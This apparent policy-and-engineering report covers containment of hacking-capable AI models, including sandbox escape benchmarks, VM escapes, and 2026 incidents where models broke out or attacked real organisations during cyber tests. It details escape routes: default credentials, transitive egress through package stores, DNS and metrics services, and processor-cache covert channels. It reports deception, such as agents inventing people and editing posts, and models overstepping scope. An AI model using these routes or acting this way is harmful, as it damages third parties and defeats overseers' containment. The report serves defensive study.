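Anthropic names its own models as potential attackers. In its August 31 post, it listed models "hacking out" of its systems alongside the theft of weights, and added that outsiders could use its models, or another company's, to attack it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also counts AI systems among insiders. By January 2027, the company aims to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

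Anthropic's Risk Reports treat the model as a separate threat from thieves. They cover self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control, under sabotage rather than weight security. They also count it as sabotage when a model keeps itself running inside the company without approval. Anthropic lists the thieves its defences should stop, but for its models it argues that they are unlikely to attempt serious sabotage and that its monitoring would probably catch them.

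Mowshowitz accepts much of this for present models but is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping. An argument about what a model is likely to do is also little help to the people building a sandbox. They need to know how skilled an attacker the sandbox has to hold, which they could learn from the lab's own hacking tests.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks hacking as one of three capabilities. It requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. It discusses safeguards against a misaligned model separately from safeguards against malicious users and security controls for the weights. For Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, the company also planned for attacks that the model starts on its own.

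Tying protection to a model's development suits this danger better than tying it to release, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the July break-in. The rule works only if the lab rates the model during training. A rating can go out of date from one checkpoint to the next, as Mythos Preview's results suggest.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends about SL2 for a model that gives significant help with cyberattacks, SL3 for one that greatly accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that could automate that research. By RAND's definitions, SL2 should stop a lone professional looking for an easy target but not a cybercrime group. That is little protection for a model that such a group would have good reason to steal. Google DeepMind also treats its own models as possible adversaries, but in the framework's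 section on misalignment, which relies mainly on monitoring. Like Anthropic, it does not count the model among the attackers it considers when setting the model's security level.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must write down a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. METR (2025) has published an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter.

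The code treats the model as a possible attacker more explicitly than the labs' own frameworks do. Its provisions on insider threats cover self-exfiltration and sabotage by models, and they list sandboxes around models alongside background checks on staff. Self-exfiltration also counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

The code does not specify how capable or well placed the insider has to be. A lab could try to satisfy it with a goal that, like Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, covers staff who have little access but excludes those who work with the weights. A regulator might not consider that adequate, since the staff who work with the weights are best placed to steal them.

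California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law holds companies to what they have published rather than setting a security level, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic handles these duties in separate documents because it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while the law attaches specific thresholds to the term.

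SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must report unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured. It must report a model that deceives the developer to defeat its controls even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Under these provisions, a developer would not have to report a theft of weights that hurt nobody, and might not have to report a break-in at another company during a hacking test.

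### What a higher level costs

Both laws leave much of the choice of attacker to the lab, so the resources that defence requires strongly influence that choice. Anthropic's work in 2026 gives some idea of the scale. In early April, its security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and started a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

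In this effort, a large group of engineers spent several months improving Anthropic's defences, including by tightening the isolation of the machines. But the Risk Report published in August still excluded states and sophisticated insiders from the attackers Anthropic claimed it could stop.

It also delayed more ambitious security work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) moved the deadline for a project on extreme security from May to September 2026 to free people for the general hardening. The project examines what research would be like in air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

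By October, the company had built prototypes in which it runs its workloads to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had done little on the accompanying physical security, but planned to move systems that run models into isolated environments soon. The public roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity, the number another lab would most need when deciding whether to do the same.

RAND assumed that labs have to keep their models available online, which limits how far they can isolate the machines that hold the weights. A model used only for research has no customers who need online access, so a lab could isolate it more completely at a lower commercial cost, although its researchers would still lose time. Most of the agents in the July attack ran a research-only model, so isolating these models first may be one of the most useful steps as well as the least expensive.

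Anthropic recommends SL4 once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, and it thinks its own systems could do this as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of its main list of security improvements by July 2027. It describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Labs can also change the thresholds, so a security target tied to one is a weaker promise than it looks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and two of the revisions changed its definition of the threshold for automated research. Anthropic explained both changes, and the threshold is hard to define. But Mowshowitz expects any frontier lab to adjust a threshold, or find another way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

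Spending on one boundary may also do nothing to protect another. In its April effort, Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The incidents it disclosed on July 30 took place in such a partner's environment, and Anthropic concluded that its own internal security had not contributed. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of containment and monitoring practices that Anthropic also follows.

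## Isolating the code a model runs and closing its routes out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet before any of them had left its container. A lab that lets a model run code therefore needs barriers both between the code and the machine it runs on and between the code and everything it could contact over the network. Labs can build both largely from software that cloud companies already use to keep their customers apart.

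### What the isolated code shares with its host

The machine that runs a sandbox is its host. A model can attack anything the code in the sandbox shares with the host, so the main difference between isolation technologies is how much they let the code share.

A container shares the most with its host, because it runs on the host's kernel. Containers start almost instantly, run at nearly full speed and accept most software unchanged. Much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers for these reasons (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). A model can escape through a flaw in the kernel or in the runtime, the program that starts each container and sets its limits. Often it can escape without a flaw, because someone has given the container more privileges than its task requires.

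A hardened container still depends on the host's kernel but exposes less of it. Administrators can remove privileges from the container and filter its system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. gVisor, a Google project, puts a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some programs don't run at all. A flaw in the substitute kernel, or in how the host's kernel handles the calls that the filter allows, can still let code escape to the host.

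A virtual machine has its own kernel. In a common arrangement on Linux, a part of the host's kernel called KVM acts as the hypervisor, and a program called QEMU imitates the hardware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) explains that the whole virtual machine then runs as one ordinary process on the host. Code inside it can't become the host's administrator without exploiting a flaw that lets it escape. But QEMU can imitate many devices, and a model can feed hostile input to the code that imitates each one. Virtual machines also take longer to start than containers and use more memory.

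Small virtual machines, or microVMs, reduce that exposure. Firecracker, developed at Amazon, uses KVM but replaces QEMU with a much smaller program that emulates only a few devices. Its virtual machines start quickly enough for every test run to have its own. Firecracker is less flexible, however, which matters when the code needs unusual hardware. In the experiments described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 5 of 33 virtual machines had a graphics processor, which required giving them direct access to its memory. Their isolation therefore also depended on a hardware unit that checks memory addresses.

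Physically separate machines share no kernel, hypervisor or processor. Giving every run its own machine is too expensive, because a lab may launch tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in one set of experiments, and has to wipe each machine before reusing it. A cheaper option is to reserve a group of machines for one risky experiment, so that a model that escapes its virtual machine reaches a host running only that experiment. The machines still need some network connection, which separate hardware doesn't protect.

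| Isolation | What the code shares with its host | Cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | Very low | Misconfiguration; flaws in the runtime or kernel |
| Hardened container | A restricted part of the kernel, or a substitute in front of it | Slower system calls; some software fails | Flaws in the substitute or in the permitted calls |
| Ordinary virtual machine | Hypervisor, imitated devices, processor | More memory, slower start | Flaws in the hypervisor, the device code or the host's kernel |
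| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor, a few devices, processor | Fewer hardware features | Flaws in the host's kernel; leaks through shared hardware |
| Separate machine | Network and management systems | Much more hardware; wiping between runs | Network routes and shared services |

Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

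### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measures how well models escape containers.

A safe test of this kind must let the model break out of its container without reaching anything important. Marchand and colleagues put each container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws and hid a flag among the virtual machine's files. A model that leaves the container can read the flag but is still inside the virtual machine. The software that directs the test runs outside both.

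The model receives a command line in the container, usually with administrator rights there, and a network connection to the virtual machine and the internet. Its instructions are to escape, but they don't specify which weakness to look for. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the model doesn't need to be stealthy. It succeeds only if it submits the exact flag.

The 18 scenarios cover three layers. Six concern the kernel, eight concern the runtime, and four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. A security expert rated their difficulty from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a specialist would need. Two other experts rated them independently and largely agreed.

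| Difficulty | Scenarios | Estimated time for a specialist | Usual weakness | Escapes by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | Misconfiguration or excessive privileges | Nearly every attempt |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | A published flaw, or a privilege that is harder to abuse | 40% for each model |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | A published flaw that takes research or several stages to exploit | None |

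The first round covered nine models. Each made five attempts per scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Among the weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The paper also reports 56% for Opus 4.5, possibly because errors interrupted 13 of that model's 90 attempts.

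GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5's rate. This probably understates its ability, because in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. Labs can't rely on models stopping early, since they also test models that they have trained to persist or that lack the usual safeguards.

Many attempts cost about $1, and the success rate rose roughly steadily each time the token budget was multiplied. A lab that runs thousands of agents gives its models thousands of cheap chances to find a mistake in the configuration.

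Some models got out in ways the designers had not planned. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first results, mentions one unintended route found during development, and the full paper lists four. In two of these, a model logged in to the surrounding virtual machine over the network instead of exploiting the container's weakness. The software for creating the virtual machines came with a standard password and a publicly known key, and the designers had left both in use, even though they were specialists building a test of sandbox security. In the other two, models used a different published flaw in the same outdated kernel. Marchand and colleagues closed all four routes.

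Newer models soon made the public test too easy. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of 90 attempts and had crashed its own sandbox in all 14. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each escaped in about two-thirds of their attempts. The newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit, so some of the improvement comes from the larger budget.

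Some escape attempts crashed the whole virtual machine, usually after an attack on the kernel. These crashes count as failures in the results, but they are dangerous in a real cluster. If many containers share that kernel, one agent's failed escape also ends the runs in the other containers.

### What known flaws can't show about unknown ones

Every scenario in SandboxEscapeBench relies on a published flaw or a familiar configuration mistake and has a known working attack. Marchand and colleagues chose them to compare models on a fixed set. But a correctly configured and fully updated host would have stopped all the intended attacks, so a lab cannot infer from even a perfect score how long such a host would contain a model.

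Models may also remember these attacks from training. Some of the flaws became public a decade ago, and the model that used the publicly known key remembered where to download it. When Marchand and colleagues told models which weakness to look for, Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios roughly doubled, while GPT-5's barely changed. This suggests that finding the flaw was a large part of the difficulty, at least for Opus 4.5. A flaw that nobody has described should be even harder to find.

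Later models can break out of a virtual machine. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape an ordinary one that used KVM and QEMU. The experiment had three rounds, and Dinaburg updated the host's software after each of the first two.

In the first round, the agent built an attack on a flaw in the host's kernel that had been made public a few weeks earlier. The attack crashed the host instead of getting out cleanly, but Dinaburg counted it as an escape, confident that the agent would have made it work with more time. In the second round, the agent combined two flaws in the library that gave the virtual machine its network connection. The fixes had not reached the host's version of Linux, and one was not labelled as a security fix. Dinaburg then rebuilt QEMU from the latest source code with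 only the features the test needed. The agent still got out, using three zero-days and a kernel flaw whose fix had not reached the host either.

This was one researcher's machine, and it was not especially well protected. It ran an older release of Linux with some processor protections turned off, and the agent worked from outside the virtual machine, with a login to it. These conditions don't account for the zero-days, which were in current software. The agent found them with little guidance over roughly 12 hours. Dinaburg advises treating such agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled and patient intruders such as state hackers.

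Researchers still rely on virtual machines because they have few alternatives. *Who Grades the Agent?* (November 2026), a study of how to protect the graders in coding tests, acknowledges both kinds of escape but assumes that containers and virtual machines will contain the model. It expects developers to patch the flaws through programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak, which uses hacking-capable models for defence. Patching helps, but in Dinaburg's second round the host was vulnerable because existing fixes had not been installed on it.

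### How far small virtual machines help

A small virtual machine omits much of the software that Dinaburg's agent attacked. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment in the Trail of Bits tests, although vulnerabilities remained. Antipov's *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (2026), a Russian news report from October, notes that Firecracker had withstood a similar test a month earlier.

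A new finding then weakened that reassurance. In August, the cloud company Vercel offered $1 million in total prizes for breaking the isolation of its sandbox product. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), the product runs customers' code, including code written by AI agents, in Firecracker virtual machines. Within three days, researchers at the security company pwn.ai found a weakness, which they later developed into a full escape on their own KVM systems.

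In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo, who found the flaw, places it in the Linux kernel's networking code and says the hypervisor was not at fault, whereas Vercel's chief executive called it a flaw in KVM. The location matters because replacing QEMU with something smaller does not remove the host's kernel. Yibelo also considered Vercel's sandbox better hardened than is usual in the industry and saw no misconfiguration in it.

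Yibelo's flaw and the two in Dinaburg's second round were all in networking code on the host. If a sandbox doesn't need a network connection, running it without one may therefore make it harder to escape, as well as harder to send data out of.

Small virtual machines (microVMs) on the same host also share a processor. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI told agents in separate microVMs to exchange made-up secrets without using a network connection or a shared file. They used the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent changed what the cache held, and another detected the change by timing its own access. This kind of leak gives an agent no control over the host, but it could carry messages like those agents left in the package store in July. Putting unrelated runs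 on separate hosts would prevent it.

### Mythos Preview's escape on request

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a network restriction failed. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The system running the sandbox was supposed to be able to reach only a few predetermined services, but the model developed what Anthropic calls a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit" and gained broad internet access. The researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

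The user had asked for the escape and the message, but the model also posted details of its exploit, unprompted, on several hard-to-find public websites. Anthropic considers this more worrying. Once an exploit is public, other people and other agents can use it after the run has ended.

The model did not escape from Anthropic altogether. Its weights were on a separate, better-protected system, and in this test it showed no ability to reach them or any internal service. The episode is good evidence that a model in the spring of 2026 could get around a limit of a few permitted connections, but weaker evidence about what a model would do unprompted, because this one had instructions to get out.

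Earlier versions of Mythos Preview also searched the memory of running programs during other tasks, and sometimes found credentials that Anthropic had meant to withhold. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents it from leaking them, and Anthropic now recommends doing this in cyber evaluations with the keys to the model's own interface.

### Routes out through permitted services

Network control usually starts with blocking egress by default, which means refusing every outgoing connection except those on an approved list. Anthropic configured its computing clusters this way during the security effort it began in April 2026. The approved list is then the weak point, because each service on it may have connections of its own.

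OpenAI's package store was one such service in July. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive access goes through another system. To enforce such a rule, a lab has to check what each permitted service can reach and whether code in the sandbox can make that service fetch an arbitrary address.

Other services besides package stores have this weakness. When OpenAI later had agents attack its defences, the agents found routes to the internet through services for metrics, logging and authentication, according to The Hacker News. In one test, which assumed that an attacker already controlled the host, the firewall correctly allowed a connection to the metrics service. The agent used that connection to reach a part of the service it should not have been able to contact, and made the service fetch a web address. Any service that fetches addresses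 on request can become an internet gateway, though engineers may not think of it as one.

The safest package store would be a fixed, read-only collection with no outside connection, because agents could not use it to forward requests or leave messages. But someone would have to add each new package in advance, and a missing one could stop an experiment. OpenAI first blocked its research containers from reaching Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from that environment. It says it is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

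Anthropic has retired some shared internal services and now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without this check, a service may trust any request from inside the network, including one from a machine that a model has taken over. The check works only while the proof of identity is secure, and OpenAI's stopped being secure when agents stole the package store's signing key.

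Agents with enough access can also change the network, as they did at OpenAI on July 19. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries or opening new paths out. The firewall that enforces a boundary should be outside the machines it restricts, and no credential reachable from those machines should allow changes to its rules. Otherwise a model that gains administrator access to a cluster can allow its own traffic through.

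### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's repairs have held up

OpenAI made its most drastic changes on July 20. It required every workload in its research container service to run in a microVM and, at first, denied all of them outbound access. It also sharply reduced their access to its controlled web cache.

The architecture OpenAI described in August is less absolute. High-risk workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research can fetch live pages through the same service if OpenAI approves each case. Two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, restrict where traffic can go. OpenAI designed the system assuming that models may take over a workload, a service or an entire machine.

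These repairs left a route open through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. In late September, during training, an agent reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS resolver. Almost every networked program needs DNS, so a sandbox that blocks web traffic may still let DNS queries through. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on October 1. Its policy is now to train its frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards justify restoring it.

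*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another attempt in November. The sandbox's approved traffic went through an intermediary called a proxy. After the proxy failed, an internal OpenAI model wrote its own network code and probed Amazon's cloud services for a way to the internet.

Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation in August. It also used automated monitors to search transcripts of recent internal evaluations, and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. Models had exploited several misconfigurations, but this did not compromise any systems outside the sandbox. These results cover only runs inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, and they depend on the monitors' ability to detect escapes. They agree with SandboxEscapeBench that configuration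 mistakes are the easiest opening for a model to find.

### When two layers fail together

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had largely depended on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI had several layers, but its package store let agents bypass more than one of them. Both companies now want multiple layers, but the extra layers help less if the same flaw can defeat them all.

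Suppose a sandbox and a network control each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same attempt is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. If one flaw opens both, they fail together in close to one attempt in 100, and the second layer adds almost no protection.

These rates are only illustrative, and a real attacker does not make 10,000 unrelated attempts. When one of OpenAI's agents found a way to the internet in July, it could tell the others, which immediately raised their chances of success. Independence between layers matters even more when agents can share what they find, because only one of them has to discover a flaw that the layers have in common.

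Layers can share a weakness. A container inside a virtual machine may run on the same version of Linux as the host, so one kernel flaw could help a model through both boundaries. Two firewalls from different makers offer little extra protection if the same administrator account controls them. OpenAI's separate controls around the sandbox and the cluster should help, provided no single stolen credential can change both. A lab can check for shared weaknesses by assuming a model has fully taken over one component and asking which other barriers would still contain it.

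Using different products for each layer reduces the shared weaknesses but leaves engineers with more software to understand and update, and a layer that nobody maintains can become another way out. Dinaburg had not known that the library behind the second escape was on the machine.

### What research loses

The clearest drawback so far is delay. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also stopped training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, mainly to build a monitor for them. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or an improved monitor.

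Blocking the internet makes some research harder for as long as it lasts, because researchers need websites for tasks that involve browsing, current information or newly released software. Saved copies can replace some of these websites, but a saved page does not respond to a purchase, a login or a message as the real one would. Models trained without the live internet will still use it in products, so labs may not see some kinds of misbehaviour until after training.

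Closing the network can also lead agents to test the remaining barriers more. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Agents looked for other routes during the blocked spreadsheet task in May, and again after the proxy failure that Kovacs reported. A broken proxy or an empty package store is therefore a security problem. When a lab cuts off a resource, it also has to find the tasks that depended on it and repair or remove them before an agent tries to get the resource some other way.

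## Preparing a cyber evaluation that stays within its limits

A strong sandbox can't keep a model away from real systems if its internet connection is open. In several of the 2026 incidents, models reached real systems without breaking out of the sandbox, because the testers had left a connection open by mistake or provided one on purpose. The problems were in the preparation, specifically in what the testers checked, whether the task could be done, and what they told the model about its limits.

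### Anthropic's four incidents

Four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional company's machines to retrieve a flag. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described three of the cases on July 30, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. Irregular built all the exercises.

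Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this until late July. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The models ran without cyber classifiers, and the seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic is most concerned about the run by Claude Mythos 5. The model found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet. It also found a document indicating that the fictional company's staff would install a certain Python package, which did not yet exist on PyPI, Python's public package repository. Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package under that name. To register an account, it tried many email providers, searched for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for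 one. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company in four runs of one exercise. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. The model downloaded user records and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it described the website as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

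The environment automatically shut down the target machine of an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, after 24 hours. The model looked for the target elsewhere and reached the internet. It spent a long time testing whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

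The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

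### Cases at Meta, Google and AISI

Meta disclosed a similar break-in in early August. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed it to its testing partner, which had accidentally given the model internet access. The partner was again Irregular. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Irregular linked the case to the same environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed, so a fault at one evaluator affected tests of two labs' models. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express counted three such companies in September 2026.

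AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cyber challenge on two simulated networks. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools. Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

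Agents also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left notes on a public website offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had done much the same through a package store inside the company.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a broader set of cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) mentions government websites among those affected. In one July case, which Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the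 overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Checking the seal before each run

At the end of August, Anthropic published practices for cyber evaluations. By default, the test should have no internet access, and the evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. The rule is justified because a model used an open route out of Irregular's environment in January, and six months later both companies still believed that the environment was sealed.

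Evaluators need to check for internet access from every machine the model can reach during the exercise, using every credential it can obtain there. Trying to load a web page from Opus 4.7's container would have revealed its direct internet connection, but a test from the starting machine alone could have missed the other three cases. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during the exercise. The internal research model could reach the internet through the target machines, and the Opus 4.6 checkpoint used the same route.

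They should also check the names used in the fictional scenario. One invented company shared its name with a real website, and a document in another exercise mentioned a package whose name anyone could register. Neither would have mattered on a sealed network, but looking up the names takes little time and gives some protection if the seal fails.

AISI knew the connection was open, so a seal check would not have helped. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is building finer controls for its simulated networks. An agent that only needs to download tools, for example, does not need to be able to post on GitHub.

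Some evaluations need the live internet. For these, Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This protects less than sealing the evaluation off from the internet, because a single action may do damage before anyone stops the run.

### Tasks that cannot be solved

Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that a task can be solved. The best evidence for this advice is OpenAI's finding that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board in the package store.

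Of the tasks that agents discussed, 93% came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 7% from the other 700. Dividing 0.93/198 by 0.07/700 gives about 47, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

This does not prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in. An agent that solves its task quickly stops and has no reason to ask for help, while a stuck agent keeps looking. OpenAI found that participation in the message board also rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed. The effects of difficulty and time are therefore hard to separate, but both suggest that an agent is dangerous when it keeps running with nothing legitimate left to try.

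Anthropic's incidents fit this pattern. The research model and the Opus 4.6 checkpoint looked elsewhere after their targets became unreachable, and Opus 4.7 did so after a long search had failed. In some runs at AISI, a misconfigured prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within its intended scope. But AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so making tasks solvable reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

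The simplest proof that a task can be solved is a working solution, which every SandboxEscapeBench scenario has. Solutions are harder to supply for the tasks labs most want, because testing the next model requires problems that the current model can't solve. Some of the 198 never-solved tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible. Removing them all would make the test safer, but the lab might no longer be able to measure the limits of its best model. It could instead keep the tasks that a human expert has shown can be solved, and run any others under tighter restrictions.

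The test software should check that the target is reachable during the run as well as before it, and end the run if it isn't, because two of Anthropic's targets failed while the model was working. The model also needs a way to give up. Anthropic tested this by resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, usually after editing what the model has seen, and count what it does next. The researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason.

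The model took this exit within four turns every time it was restarted at the moment its target disappeared. When it was restarted later, after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it took the exit within ten turns only 40% of the time. An exit is therefore most useful early, before the model has settled on another plan. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint tried to leave without being encouraged to, and a working exit command would probably have ended that run before it harmed anyone.

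### Scope as an instruction

Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the targets, actions and network boundaries that are in scope. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the environment and leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

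Resampling the Opus 4.7 run supports telling the model what it is permitted to access. The model acted against the real company's site in about 69% of replays when nothing was changed, and in about 67% when it saw a domain registration record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so further proof made little difference, but it had not been clearly told that it lacked permission.

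The timing of the instruction also mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn came between the reminder and the harmful action, and in 40% when three turns did.

Some of these runs lasted around 2,000 actions, so a sentence at the top of the prompt may have little effect by the end. The problem may be smaller than the experiment suggests, because the reminder came when an attack was already under way, and a limit stated at the start could keep the model from planning the attack. Still, repeating the scope during a long run seems a sensible precaution and takes almost no effort.

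After the July break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises systems outside the scope of ExploitGym. Research models normally run with short, generic instructions. OpenAI replaced these with the standing instructions and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, this change could cut the rate of out-of-scope intrusion by more than 99%.

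That is a very large effect for an easy change. However, OpenAI altered the instructions and the harness together, so we can't tell from this result how much the wording contributed. A lab would also want to know whether the production setup lowers the model's score on the intended task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged in their reasoning that doing so was out of scope, then carried on. Instructions make an intrusion less likely, but the sandbox still has to contain the model when it ignores them.

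### The same rules for outside evaluators

All four of Anthropic's incidents and the one at Meta took place in an outside company's environment, and AISI is also an outside evaluator. A lab that secures only its own sandboxes does not protect these outside tests.

Anthropic's practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. The partner must also monitor each run live, using a monitor informed of the exercise's scope. It should have the model probe the sandbox before the evaluation starts. Anthropic has resumed external cyber evaluations under these practices. Irregular told ABC News in August that it was writing its own paper on containment.

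Written rules directly address the cause that Anthropic identified. Each company had assumed something about the environment that the other could have corrected, and a check before each run makes them compare those assumptions. Meta attributed the fault to its partner's error, while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding on both sides and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic's approach is more useful for a lab, because the lab supplies the dangerous model and can withhold it until the evaluator has shown that the environment is sealed.

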